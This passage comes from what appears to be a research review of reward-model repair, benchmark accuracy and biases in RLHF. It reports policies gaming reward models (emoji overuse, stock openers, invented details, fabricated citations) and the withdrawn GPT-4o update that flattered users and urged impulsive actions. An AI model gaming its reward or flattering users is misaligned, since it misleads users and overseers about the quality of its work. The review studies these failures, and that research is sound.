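Baldo and colleagues' result could mean that a policy will always find another exploit, or only that they stopped after one repair. The number of repairs is probably not the whole explanation, since Wolf and colleagues saw a clear improvement after their first. The labels may explain more of the difference. Wolf and colleagues used a gold model to compare all the sampled responses, so their labels also penalized exploits that nobody had identified, while Baldo and colleagues' new labels covered only the exploits on their list.

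A math experiment also suggests that accurate, up-to-date labels matter. *Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) updated the reward model at every training step, using answers that a rule-based checker had confirmed as correct and versions of them altered to be wrong. With a fixed reward model, the policy's accuracy on a set of 500 math problems fell from about 58% to below 52% around step 120. With the updated reward model, accuracy reached 58.05%. This method depends on a correctness check that counseling and creative writing lack.

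New attacks on repaired systems usually find fewer or weaker exploits. In *ARES* (2026), repeated repair of both the reward model and the policy cut the success rate of a search for safety failures from 63.5% to 4.3%. In *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models* (2026), which studies reward models that score each step of a solution, exploits also became much rarer after repair, but a new attack could still find some that raised the score. Optimizing a policy against the repaired model could find them too.

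The least encouraging figures come from rubrics, which are weighted lists of what an answer should contain. Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution*, had a language model write useless answers that score well on a rubric, then repaired the rubric and attacked it again. The second attack succeeded in 247 of 293 cases, although the exploits' average lead over honest answers shrank. However, they counted an attack as successful unless the honest answer scored at least 0.20 higher, so some of these "exploits" may have scored below the honest answer. Repair can evidently help even when many exploits remain, since policies trained with the attack-and-repair step scored 2.7 points higher on a medical benchmark than policies trained without it.

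The longest series of repairs comes from Meta. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a chat model for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta repeatedly retrained the reward models on new conversations because each one soon became outdated. Accuracy on annotators' comparisons from the next batch of conversations was only 56% to 62%, but it rose to between 72% and 74% once that batch was added to the training data.

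Even after many rounds, the twelfth version overoptimized its reward model. The reward model scored its responses above the previous version's in 70.7% of comparisons on user conversations, well above the usual 50% to 65%, but a measure of how much people used the product fell by 2.9%. Emoji use also jumped, although Nie and colleagues filter their training comparisons by differences in emoji count to keep the reward model from learning to favor emoji. Later versions recovered after they changed the data and annotation guidelines and limited how far the policy could raise its score. The recovery therefore can't be credited to retraining alone, and they measured engagement, which is a poor substitute for quality.

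Not every decline over repeated rounds comes from a flaw in the reward model. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) reports that earlier algorithms for repeated RLHF collapse after some number of batches, and that a small change to the policy's update rule prevents the collapse.

These results suggest that repair helps, since exploitation usually becomes rarer or takes longer to develop, but they provide no evidence that two or three rounds are enough to eliminate it. A more decisive test would repeat Baldo and colleagues' experiment for several rounds, with psychologists comparing the latest policy's replies each time. Measuring whether each new reward model still favored the old exploits would show whether the policy had found new flaws or was still using those the repair had missed.

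## How well accuracy on fixed test sets predicts policy outcomes

The most direct way to test a repaired reward model is to train a policy against it, but this is slow and expensive. Most developers start with accuracy, the share of test prompts on which the reward model gives the better response the highest score. Accuracy predicts the results of best-of-n selection fairly well, and it identifies reward models that are too poor to train against. Among decent reward models, however, it only weakly predicts which one will produce the best policy in reinforcement learning, and in some experiments the more accurate ones produced worse policies.

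### What RewardBench 2 and RM-Bench measure

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them unpublished questions from real conversations with chatbots. On most prompts, a reward model has to score one good response above three bad ones, so guessing gives 25% instead of the usual 50%. Five domains cover factual accuracy, math, safety, staying on topic and precise instructions such as "Answer without the letter u". The sixth, Ties, has questions with several right answers, such as naming a color of the rainbow. A reward model does well on Ties if it scores every right answer above every wrong one and gives the right ones similar scores.

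RewardBench 2 does not vary style independently of quality, so a strong length bias can go unnoticed. Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *RM-Bench*, designed their test around that problem. They collected 1,327 prompts in chat, safety, math and code, each with a right and a wrong response. GPT-4o wrote most of the responses on both sides, so a reward model can't succeed just by recognizing the stronger writer. Every response comes in three styles: concise, detailed, and detailed with formatting. Pairing each version of the right response with each version of the wrong one gives nine comparisons per prompt, in three groups:

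- **Easy:** the right response has the more elaborate style.
- **Normal:** both have the same style.
- **Hard:** the wrong response has the more elaborate style.

In one example about Schrödinger's cat, a reward model gave 4.48 to a correct sentence about quantum superposition and 4.47 to the same sentence made wrong by replacing "superposition" with "entanglement". It gave 4.66 to a longer version of the wrong sentence.

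| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% | 70.1% |
| OffsetBias | 84.6% | 72.2% | 50.2% | 69.0% |
| FsfairX | 86.5% | 71.3% | 43.3% | 67.0% |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5% | 67.6% | 69.4% | 64.8% |

The Skywork model had the highest average score of the nearly 40 models Liu and colleagues tested, yet it scored below chance on hard pairs, including 28.4% in math and 30.7% in code. It can often pick the correct response when the styles match, so the low scores come from style outweighing correctness.

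Hard accuracy can be misleading on its own because a reward model biased against elaborate answers will do well on hard pairs for the wrong reason. SOLAR, a chat model that can also score responses, did better on hard pairs than on easy ones. The gap between easy and hard accuracy is a better measure of style bias. It is 43 points for FsfairX and 34 for OffsetBias, its debiased version, so the retraining narrowed the gap but left most of it. The gap also combines the effects of length and formatting, so a decrease in one bias can hide an increase in another, such as OffsetBias's stronger preference for lists.

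### Strong prediction for best-of-n

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, trained ten reward models on the same preference data, after flipping a different share of the labels for each. Each took a turn as the gold model while the other nine served as proxies, which gave 90 pairs. For each pair, they optimized Llama-3-8B-Instruct against the proxy and calculated

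(gold reward after optimizing the proxy − starting gold reward) / (gold reward after optimizing the gold model − starting gold reward).

A ratio of 1 means the proxy did as well as the gold model. Under best-of-n sampling, this ratio had a Spearman correlation of 0.75 with the proxy's accuracy on the original RewardBench.

Accuracy would be all that a developer needed if a proxy's errors were normally distributed and independent of quality. Let ρ be the correlation between proxy and gold reward. The equations that Wen and colleagues derive for this case simplify to

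accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π,

and each point of proxy reward gained through optimization brings ρ² points of gold reward. An accuracy of 75% then means that half of every gain is real. At 90% accuracy about nine tenths is real, and at 60% only about one tenth.

The actual results did not fit this pattern. With one gold model, gold reward hardly fell as best-of-n optimization increased, whichever proxy was used to select responses. With another, it fell under nearly every proxy, although the accuracies were similar. Some errors must therefore have depended on the responses, even though the only deliberate difference between the reward models was random label noise.

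Malik and colleagues ran a much larger test. They sampled 16 responses per prompt from Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open model whose only post-training was supervised fine-tuning, and had 113 reward models each pick the best one. The reward models' RewardBench 2 scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.87 with the average performance of their picks across seven benchmarks in areas such as math, code and general knowledge. Of the RewardBench 2 domain scores, factuality was the most predictive, and math predicted performance in math and code particularly well.

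The range of reward models and the choice of policy both favor a high correlation here. The 113 reward models include very weak ones, which are easy to tell from strong ones. Malik and colleagues also deliberately chose a fairly weak policy, because stronger policies answered correctly so often that the choice among 16 responses made little difference. The result is therefore less informative about choosing between two good reward models for a capable policy.

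### Weaker prediction for training

When Wen and colleagues used PPO instead of best-of-n, the correlation between accuracy and policy outcomes fell from 0.75 to 0.61. Their conditions should favor accuracy as a predictor, because the policy and all ten reward models started from the same language model, the test prompts were also the training prompts, and random label noise is a simpler flaw than a length bias.

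Malik and colleagues trained Tulu 3 8B SFT with PPO against 17 reward models. Before training, the policy averaged 54.1 on nine benchmarks. The table groups the reward models by how well they matched the policy and the training prompts.

| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 score | Policy's average after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching lineage and prompts | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Matching, but with flipped preference labels | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 38.0–56.4 |
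| Matching lineage, different prompts | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Different lineage | 3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.5–56.4 |

RewardBench 2 correctly identified the reward models with flipped labels. Among the nine that matched the policy, a 19-point difference in accuracy barely affected the policy's performance. The three most accurate reward models improved the policy little, apparently because they came from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, whose post-training differs from Tulu's. In the published scores for the 14 reward models without flipped labels, RewardBench 2 accuracy has a correlation of −0.72 with the PPO result and +0.66 with the best-of-n result.

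The evidence for the effect of lineage comes from three reward models and one policy, although the effect persisted with a smaller KL coefficient and appeared with other benchmarks. Malik and colleagues report the best checkpoint of each run, so a reward model that caused a steep decline late in training could look as good as one that did not. The similar results of the nine matching models are therefore no evidence that they resist overoptimization equally well.

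*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li et al., 2024) is the only study here that used human votes to judge the trained policies. Nine reward models each scored 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts, and the researchers used DPO to train a separate copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on each reward model's preference pairs. Chatbot Arena users then cast 12,190 votes in comparisons among these nine policies and three models without this training. The reward models' scores on Preference Proxy Evaluations, a test set that Frick and colleagues built from earlier human votes and questions with checkable answers, had a correlation of 0.77 with the policies' ratings from these votes.

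Accuracy on the human votes was the best predictor, and the correlation rose to 0.80 when Frick and colleagues judged each reward model by its weakest categories instead of its average. They suggest that a policy can exploit a weakness in any one domain. RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the ratings of these policies. These results come from nine reward models, and with so few, an observed correlation of 0.77 is compatible with a true one anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.95. Frick and colleagues also compared many metrics and categories before arriving at the best.

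Five of the nine reward models also appear in RM-Bench's published ranking. Of these five, Nemotron-4-340B had the highest hard accuracy (56.1%) but produced the lowest-rated policy, and InternLM2-7B had the lowest hard accuracy (45.1%) but produced the highest-rated policy. Chatbot Arena users tend to vote for longer answers, so a reward model that also favors longer answers may produce a policy they rate highly but score badly on RM-Bench. Which benchmark predicts better depends partly on whether developers want to satisfy users' preference for length.

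Liu and colleagues report a correlation of 0.55 between reward models' scores on RM-Bench and the performance of PPO policies in math, code and safety, compared with 0.21 for RewardBench. But they tested only four reward models. Their p-value of 0.07 is consistent with a calculation on 12 data points, one for each reward model in each subject, which would treat the three results from each reward model as independent. This is too little evidence to call the correlation strong, as they do.

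*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether reward models can recognize what a particular user wants. It describes the correlation between accuracy and policy outcomes as strong, but the Spearman values, calculated from six reward models, are 0.26 for best-of-16 and 0.37 for PPO. With only six models, even a correlation of 0.8 would not be statistically significant.

### Test prompts and training prompts

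Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, trained four small policies against each of 13 reward models, three times each, using RLOO. They used a separate reward model, ArmoRM, for the gold reward. They measured the 13 reward models' accuracy on responses to the training prompts and on RewardBench 2. They relabeled the preferences in both sets with ArmoRM, so differences between the two sets of results can't be due to different standards of quality.

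For three of the policies, the published averages give these Spearman correlations between accuracy and the gain in gold reward.

| Policy | Accuracy on training prompts | Accuracy on RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | −0.11 | −0.40 |
| OLMo-2-1B-SFT | −0.21 | −0.89 |

Accuracy on the training prompts was almost no help in choosing among these reward models, and accuracy on RewardBench 2 was misleading. Shang and colleagues found similar trends for accuracy on training prompts when they used another gold model or had a GPT model judge the policies, so ArmoRM's own biases are probably not the main cause of the weak relationship there.

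The results also depended heavily on the policy. The reward model InternLM2-1.8B, which had an accuracy of 82.8% on the training prompts, produced the largest gain of all 13 reward models for OLMo. With the smaller Llama policy, it lowered gold reward by 1.9 points, while the other 12 raised it by 0.35 to 0.46. No single accuracy figure could have predicted both outcomes, which is what the insufficiency theorem would lead us to expect.

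Matching lineage explains only part of this. The reward model GRM-Llama3.2-3B produced the best result for both Llama policies but only the eleventh-best for OLMo, which fits Malik and colleagues' finding. However, a reward model based on Google's Gemma came second for one Llama policy and third for the other.

### Errors among the highest scores

Accuracy weights every test pair equally, whereas optimization favors the responses with the highest scores. A flaw confined to the top-scoring 1% of responses can do great damage under strong optimization, but it lowers accuracy by at most two percentage points, because only about 2% of random pairs contain such a response.

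Wen and colleagues sorted responses by gold reward and built test sets from different parts of the ranking. Accuracy best predicted best-of-n results on pairs of a middling response and a poor one, and PPO results on pairs of a very good response and a middling one. The difference probably arises because PPO moves the policy further toward high-scoring responses. A test set that mainly contrasts good answers with obvious failures therefore suits best-of-n better than reinforcement learning.

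### Responses that the test set lacks

A test set can't reveal errors on kinds of responses it doesn't contain. Suppose a reward model adds two points to any reply that opens with "Okay", and no reply in the test set opens that way. The flaw won't affect the model's accuracy on the test, but a policy can learn to open its replies with "Okay", as one of Baldo and colleagues' policies did in most of its replies.

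*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) points out that during RLHF, the reward model scores only the policy's own responses to the training prompts. Public benchmarks usually contain neither those responses nor those prompts. In Wen and colleagues' experiments, testing reward models on responses from the policy that training starts from did not consistently make accuracy a better predictor of policy outcomes. The correlation rose slightly for PPO, from 0.61 to 0.65, and fell for best-of-n, from 0.75 to 0.64.

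The prompts seem to matter more. As GPT-4o rewrote a growing share of the test prompts, the correlation with PPO results steadily weakened. Malik and colleagues' results with mismatched training prompts and Shang and colleagues' results with two accuracy measures also support this. But responses from the starting policy don't include the exploits that appear only during training. None of these studies measures accuracy on the optimized policy's responses, which should contain the errors that matter most.

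### Scores that differ too little

A reward model's accuracy depends only on the order of its scores, but the speed of training also depends on how far apart they are. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* shows that if a reward model gives nearly the same score to all of a policy's responses to a prompt, policy-gradient training (such as PPO) has almost nothing to learn from and progresses very slowly. A less accurate reward model with more widely spread scores can then do better.

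Suppose a policy is equally likely to give any of four responses, whose gold rewards are 0, 1, 2 and 3.

| Gold reward | Score from model A | Score from model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.0 |
| 1 | 0.51 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.52 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.53 | 0.3 |

Model A ranks all six pairs correctly, and model B gets one wrong. By the covariance rule, gold reward at first rises in proportion to its covariance with the model's score, which is 0.0125 for A and 0.1 for B. Gold reward therefore initially rises eight times as fast when the policy is optimized against B, the less accurate model.

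Debiasing can narrow the spread of rewards among responses to the same prompt without changing their ranking much. The debiased model may then look safer only because the policy optimized against it has moved less, as with the changes in reward scale described earlier.

### Errors that do no harm, or help

Some ranking errors have no effect on the policy. For example, if the policy's responses to a prompt score 0 on average, and the reward model gives −2 to a terrible answer and −3 to a less bad one, the order is wrong, but training discourages both because both score below average. Shang and colleagues prove that errors on sufficiently rare responses also barely change the course of training.

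They also prove that an error can help. In their simplest setting, training raises or lowers a response's logit, the number that the policy converts into a probability, at the rate

π(y) · (r(y) − V),

where π(y) is the response's current probability, r(y) its reward and V the policy's average reward. A common response with a decent reward can therefore gain much faster than a rare one with an excellent reward.

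A reward model's error can help a policy learn the best answer sooner. Suppose a policy writes an excellent answer (true reward 1) 1% of the time, a decent one (0.8) 20% of the time, and each of 79 poor ones (−1) 1% of the time. The average reward is −0.62. Training on the true reward initially raises the decent answer's logit at a rate of 0.284 and the excellent one's at 0.016. The policy comes to favor the decent answer, and the probability of the excellent one falls at first. If the reward model wrongly gives the decent answer −1, only the excellent answer's logit rises. Shang and colleagues show that the delay this error avoids can be arbitrarily long if the excellent answer is rare enough at the start.

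The reverse case is harmful even without reward hacking in the usual sense. A bad but common response that gets a middling score can delay the policy's improvement for a long time, even though a better response scores higher.

The proofs cover a simplified policy with one prompt and exact gradients, but Shang and colleagues observed something similar when they trained a real language model, Qwen3-1.7B, to follow two instructions at once. When one instruction was much easier and the policy got half the reward for following either, it sometimes learned only the easy one. When it was rewarded only for following both, it could learn both, but in about half of those runs it learned neither.

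These results make it harder to judge a debiased reward model. One that scores competent but padded answers too low has overcorrected by any accuracy test, but it might still speed up training if the policy often produces such answers and rarely produces better ones. With another policy, the same error could just remove useful signal.

Shang and colleagues used the theory to define "harm-aware" accuracy, which doesn't count a wrong ranking as an error if all the worse responses score below the policy's average. It usually predicted the gain in gold reward better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlation stayed below 0.4 for every policy in their main experiment.

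### How much accuracy predicts

| Reward models compared | Test | Optimization | Correlation with policy outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 of very different quality | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | 0.87 |
| 10 with different label noise | RewardBench | Best-of-n | 0.75 |
| 10 with different label noise | RewardBench | PPO | 0.61 |
| 9 popular ones | Preference Proxy Evaluations | DPO | 0.77 |
| 4 with different training data | RM-Bench | PPO | 0.55 |
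| 14 without flipped labels | RewardBench 2 | PPO | −0.72 |
| 13 of varied quality | Training prompts | RLOO | −0.21 to 0.14 |
| 13 of varied quality | RewardBench 2 | RLOO | −0.89 to −0.24 |

The values are not strictly comparable, since some are Pearson and some Spearman correlations, and the studies measure policy quality differently. Still, the two best-of-n studies agree with each other, while the training studies do not. DPO on responses from the starting policy is closer to best-of-n than to PPO, so Frick and colleagues' high correlation is not much of an exception.

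Among the larger comparisons, accuracy best predicted PPO outcomes when the reward models differed only in random noise, shared the policy's starting point and faced the same prompts in the test as in training. The negative results come from reward models of different origins, like those a developer would find on a public leaderboard. Malik and colleagues conclude that developers should apply the recipe of a top-scoring reward model to their own base model and prompts, instead of using the finished reward model.

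A very low score on a fixed test set is therefore a good reason to reject a reward model, and a high score is a reasonable basis for choosing one for best-of-n. For reinforcement learning, a lead of a few points over another decent reward model is almost no evidence that it will produce a better policy.

### Debiased reward models

None of these studies tests whether accuracy predicts the effect of debiasing. Two of them include OffsetBias, but neither includes FsfairX for comparison. In Frick and colleagues' experiment, the policy trained with OffsetBias had the fourth-highest rating of the nine, at 1,200, compared with 1,178 for the untrained model. In Shang and colleagues' experiment, OffsetBias was the most accurate of the 13 reward models on the training prompts, at 86.4%, but its gains in gold reward ranked sixth, tenth and seventh for the three policies in the earlier table.

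Liu and colleagues' four PPO runs are the closest evidence that a bias test predicts bias in the policy. Reward models with higher hard accuracy on chat produced policies whose results depended less on length and formatting. However, these reward models differed in their training data, and none had been debiased.

A developer who repairs a reward model wants to know whether the repaired model is better than the original, which is a narrower question than how it ranks among 113 unrelated models. Accuracy is unlikely to show whether a repair helped, because most repairs barely change it. Accuracy stayed almost the same for ODIN, whose policies improved in the original experiment, and for Baldo and colleagues' retrained reward model, whose policy still declined. A direct test would repair a dozen reward models in several ways, train a policy against each version, and compare the changes in accuracy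 and the easy–hard gap with the changes in gold reward.

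## Observations of released reward models and assistants

Most of the training runs described so far used policies with fewer than 10 billion parameters and lasted a few hundred steps. Released reward models and assistants offer evidence at a realistic scale, with the data that developers use. Audits can identify the biases that remain in a reward model after developers have tried to remove some of them, and tests of assistants can identify the habits that reach users. Neither can establish that debiasing a reward model caused a habit, because assistants go through several stages of training, developers rarely publish the rewards they used, and no two known assistants differ only in whether their reward model was debiased.

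### What remains after curation against verbosity

Fein and colleagues audited five reward models. The developers of four of these curated the training data against wordy answers, so the four are among the closest released equivalents of a debiased reward model. Several of them have the reversed length bias noted earlier, and can score a padded correct solution to a math problem (477 words on average) below a wrong one (184 words).

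This reversed length bias appears only for some kinds of responses. The Skywork Llama 8B model penalized padded math solutions, but its scores on RewardBench 2 responses correlated positively with length (+0.27). It also slightly favored longer answers to the same prompt in the best-of-64 tests on open-ended instructions. A single length correction can't fix both errors, because they have opposite signs. Fein and colleagues attribute the reversal to data curation, which is plausible but untested because they had no version of these models trained on uncurated data.

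The penalty for hedging was more consistent. Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" in front of correct answers, and the reward models' accuracy at ranking them above wrong answers fell by 22.6% on average. In another test, they added a label of low, medium or high confidence to each answer and recorded which label scored highest. The correlation between the favored label and the reward model's accuracy ranged from 0.00 to 0.35, so these models would do little to reward a policy for matching its stated confidence to its accuracy.

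Agreement with the user also remained a problem. The next table covers only questions that the reward model got right when the user suggested no answer.

| Reward model | Favors the user's wrong answer | Favors the user's correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 63% | 60% |
| AllenAI Llama 8B | 58% | 100% |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 43% | 84% |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 31% | 89% |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 24% | 96% |

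The newer models did better than DeBERTa, but they also differ from it in size and architecture, so curation may not explain the improvement. Fein and colleagues' probe reduced the penalty for hedging but could not remove the agreement bias without side effects.

Fein and colleagues also found two biases that debiasing methods rarely target. All five reward models favored some positions in a list of answer options. Their scores also depended on whether a response resembled the writing of particular language models. The researchers measured how probable each of 4,800 responses was under one language model compared with nine others, and correlated this with the reward. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in absolute value, but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some language models. A policy might therefore raise its score by imitating another model's style, and measurements of length, confidence and agreement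 could miss this. This sensitivity might also help explain why reward models tend to work better with policies of the same lineage.

*Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) likewise reports that Skywork Llama 8B remains highly susceptible to several biases. But Fein and colleagues used questions with checkable answers in most of their tests and did not examine which of these biases a policy learns during training.

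### When the caveat belongs in the answer

A generic hedge in front of a correct answer adds little, so there is some reason to give the hedged answer a lower reward score. *HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) tested cases in which removing a caveat makes the answer worse. Its benchmark, RewardHackBench, has 1,203 pairs of a sound response and a flawed one, 784 of them about law, policy or compliance. Two New York attorneys drafted or revised the questions and sound responses, GPT-5-mini rewrote each sound response to introduce one flaw, and three law students reviewed the pairs. The flawed versions were on average only 1% longer, so length can explain little of the result.

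The table shows how often eight reward models scored the sound response higher on the 967 test pairs. In the "fake authority" pairs, the flawed response relies on invented or unsupported authority.

| Reward model | All pairs | Stripped hedges | Fake authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V2 Qwen 0.6B | 67.5% | 71.4% | 56.6% |
| InternLM2 1.8B | 70.0% | 74.3% | 89.9% |
| GRM Llama 3B | 74.1% | 21.4% | 55.1% |
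| Skywork V2 Llama 3B | 82.8% | 75.7% | 78.3% |
| RM-Mistral 7B | 71.0% | 57.1% | 83.8% |
| Skywork Llama 8B (earlier version) | 84.1% | 62.9% | 72.2% |
| FsfairX 8B | 71.8% | 40.0% | 81.3% |
| InternLM2 20B | 79.9% | 77.1% | 83.8% |

Results vary widely by type of flaw, which the average does not show. The GRM model ranked fourth overall but scored the response with its hedges intact higher in only 15 of 70 pairs. FsfairX did so in 28 of 70, which is low but could be chance. The other six models favored the intact response, so not every model penalizes useful caveats. The two responses are about equally long, so length bias does not explain the penalty here and correcting for length would not remove it.

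A GRM model, apparently the same one, produced the highest gold reward for both Llama policies in Shang and colleagues' experiment. Either its penalty on caveats did little harm on those prompts, or the scores from ArmoRM, the gold model, did not reflect the harm. *reward-lens* (2026) reports that ArmoRM scores confident wording higher and a Skywork model scores it lower, but this is weak evidence because it comes from only two pairs.

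Liu and colleagues also repaired all eight models by removing directions associated with certain flaws from the final layer's weights. Each repair targeted the three or four professional categories in which the model had done worst. The repairs raised the preference for sound responses in those categories by an average of 21 points. The GRM model's accuracy on RM-Bench's hard chat pairs also rose, from 32% to 64%, but its accuracy on hard math pairs fell from 36% to 29%. Both benchmarks use fixed pairs, so it is unknown whether a policy trained against the edited model would keep its caveats.

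### Searching for unlisted biases

An audit that starts from a list of known biases will miss the others. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, therefore searched for new ones in the V2 version of Skywork Llama 8B, the model that Fein and colleagues audited. Their method needs only the reward model's scores:

1. A language model reads sampled responses with their scores and suggests features that high-scoring responses share.
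2. Language models rewrite responses to add or remove each feature while changing as little else as possible.
3. The search keeps the features that raise the reward but make a judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, prefer the other version. It then tries variations of them.

Searches on 20 topics produced 17 candidate biases, all from seven of the topics. On new prompts, ten of the biases had statistically significant effects on both the reward model and the judge, in opposite directions.

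The most worrying result is the preference for made-up quotations mentioned earlier, which the search found on questions about events that never happened. Wang and colleagues then tested a broader version by adding specific but false details about the event. The details raised the score by 2.52 points on average, but the judge preferred the responses containing them only 15.6% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a 2.52-point lead implies that people would choose the response with the invented details about 93% of the time.

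The strangest result was a preference for three spaces between words, a finding that began with a typing error in one sampled response. On questions about political opinions, the triple-spaced version scored higher, although the judge almost never preferred it. The bias also appeared on many other conversational topics, but not all.

The covariance rule implies that the two biases pose different risks. Policies almost never put three spaces between words, so training would at first create very little pressure to do so. Invented details are already common, and training can make them rarer, as it did with one of the two proxies in the simulation that used questions about nonexistent studies and novels. A reward model that favors invention could prevent that improvement.

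Biases can also depend on the kind of prompt. Of the seven kinds of formatting tested, the Skywork model favored only bold type across a broad mix of prompts, but it also strongly favored lists on requests for how-to guides. Lists may well suit such guides, but the difference shows that a mixed test set can miss a strong preference on one kind of prompt.

Wang and colleagues relied on the judge rather than human ratings to decide what counts as undesirable, and they trained no policy. They speculate that rewards for invented content may be one reason RLHF makes models more convincing.

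### Fabricated citations

Assistants trained to make their answers look well supported might invent sources when they have none. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, tested this with a preregistered plan. The 900 questions covered US federal case law, scientific literature and medicine. A third concerned well-known works, a third obscure but real ones, and a third had no correct citation.

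The main analysis covered three families of open models with 8, 13 and 70 billion parameters. It used four checkpoints from each family: the pretrained base model and the versions saved after supervised fine-tuning, after DPO and at final release. Naboulsi later added three more checkpoints, including a fourth base model. The table gives the estimated share of answers with at least one fabricated citation.

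| Checkpoints | Plain question | Prompt asks for citations |
|---|---|---|
| 3 base | 9.0% | 0.8% |
| 9 post-trained | 34.2% | 73.7% |
| 4 base, after the addition | 11.9% | 10.1% |
| 11 post-trained, after the addition | 35.2% | 74.9% |

The increase in post-trained models is the best-supported result. It appeared in all three subject areas, and asking for a longer answer without mentioning sources had a much smaller effect, raising the rate only to about 45%. The exact size of the increase depends on how Naboulsi checked the citations. The registered procedure accepted some fabricated citations as real, and correcting this raised the figure from 57.2% to 73.7%. A language-model judge decided most of the doubtful cases, and in a hand-checked sample it was wrong about one in five of the citations it called fabricated.

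The decrease in base models is weaker evidence because these models rarely cite anything. One included a citation in only 5% of its answers, so a low fabrication rate doesn't mean that they cite carefully. The fourth base model, Qwen2.5-72B, behaved like the post-trained models, and its fabrication rate rose from 48% to 72%.

These observations do not show that a reward model caused the fabrication. Post-training teaches models to follow instructions, and a model that has learned to supply two citations on request may supply them even when it cannot produce real ones. The timing also makes a reward model a less likely cause, because most of the increase was present after supervised fine-tuning, which uses no reward model, and the last stage added nothing measurable. The preference stage used DPO, which trains no separate reward model, and the final stage for two of the three families used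 rewards from automatic correctness checks.

Naboulsi had also predicted that post-training would increase fabrication most for obscure works, where the incentive to invent a reference is strongest. That prediction failed in the original analysis and again with the three added checkpoints.

One experiment shows how a reward could encourage fabrication. Naboulsi trained a simple scoring model on surface features of citations, without checking whether the cited works existed. It preferred the final release's answer to the base model's in 86% of pairs from a model family it had not seen in training. When both answers had the same number of citations, the preference almost disappeared. A reward that counts sources without checking them would therefore favor post-trained answers, but there is no evidence that these models' developers used one. To test for a causal effect, researchers would have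 to train two policies from the same starting point, with rewards that differ only in the credit they give to unverified citations.

### Shorter answers that side with the user

A length repair can change how often a policy agrees with users only if length and agreement are related in its responses. Lamparth and colleagues found such a relationship in the 14,375 Reddit advice responses described earlier, where those that endorsed the poster were 124.5 characters shorter (95% interval 108.9 to 140.0). When the same models only had to say who was at fault, siding with the poster was not reliably associated with length (the difference was 15 characters, with an interval that included zero). The relationship therefore seems to depend on how a model expresses agreement.

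At about four characters per token, 124.5 characters is roughly 31 tokens. A response that much shorter would receive about 2.5 points more reward under the strongest penalty in Lamparth and colleagues' length-penalty run. This could be enough to favor an endorsement over a more critical answer, although sycophancy did not change significantly in that run.

The analysis also doesn't quite measure the within-prompt differences that the covariance rule requires. The data contain about 1,800 responses per model, so if each model answered each post only once, the analysis compares different models, adjusted for each model's usual length. Sampling many responses to each post from a single model would show whether its shorter answers are also more agreeable.

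### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, on April 25, 2025, and began withdrawing it three days later because the updated model was too eager to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is a rare case of a developer explaining how a changed mix of rewards may have altered a released assistant. It reports that the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions.

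The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check". OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published earlier that week, says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

A made-up example shows how a change of weights can have this effect. Suppose the primary signal scores a flattering answer one point below a frank one, while user ratings score it two points above. If the primary signal has 80% of the weight and user ratings have the rest, the flattering answer is 0.4 points behind. If the primary signal has 60%, the flattering answer is 0.2 points ahead. OpenAI has not published the real weights.

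OpenAI had tested the updated model's behavior as well as its rewards. The model did well on fixed evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. But OpenAI's A/B tests rely partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which the new reward also used, so the test could share the reward's bias toward agreeable answers. OpenAI's release process had no evaluation for sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off, but the company released it because the other results were positive.

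No debiased reward model is known to have been involved, and OpenAI doesn't mention correcting for length, formatting or any other bias, so the case is not an example of bias substitution. The explanation is also OpenAI's own early assessment. The same update changed how the model used memory and newer data, and OpenAI says each change had looked beneficial by itself. Retraining the model without the user-rating signal would help separate these causes, but OpenAI does not report doing this.
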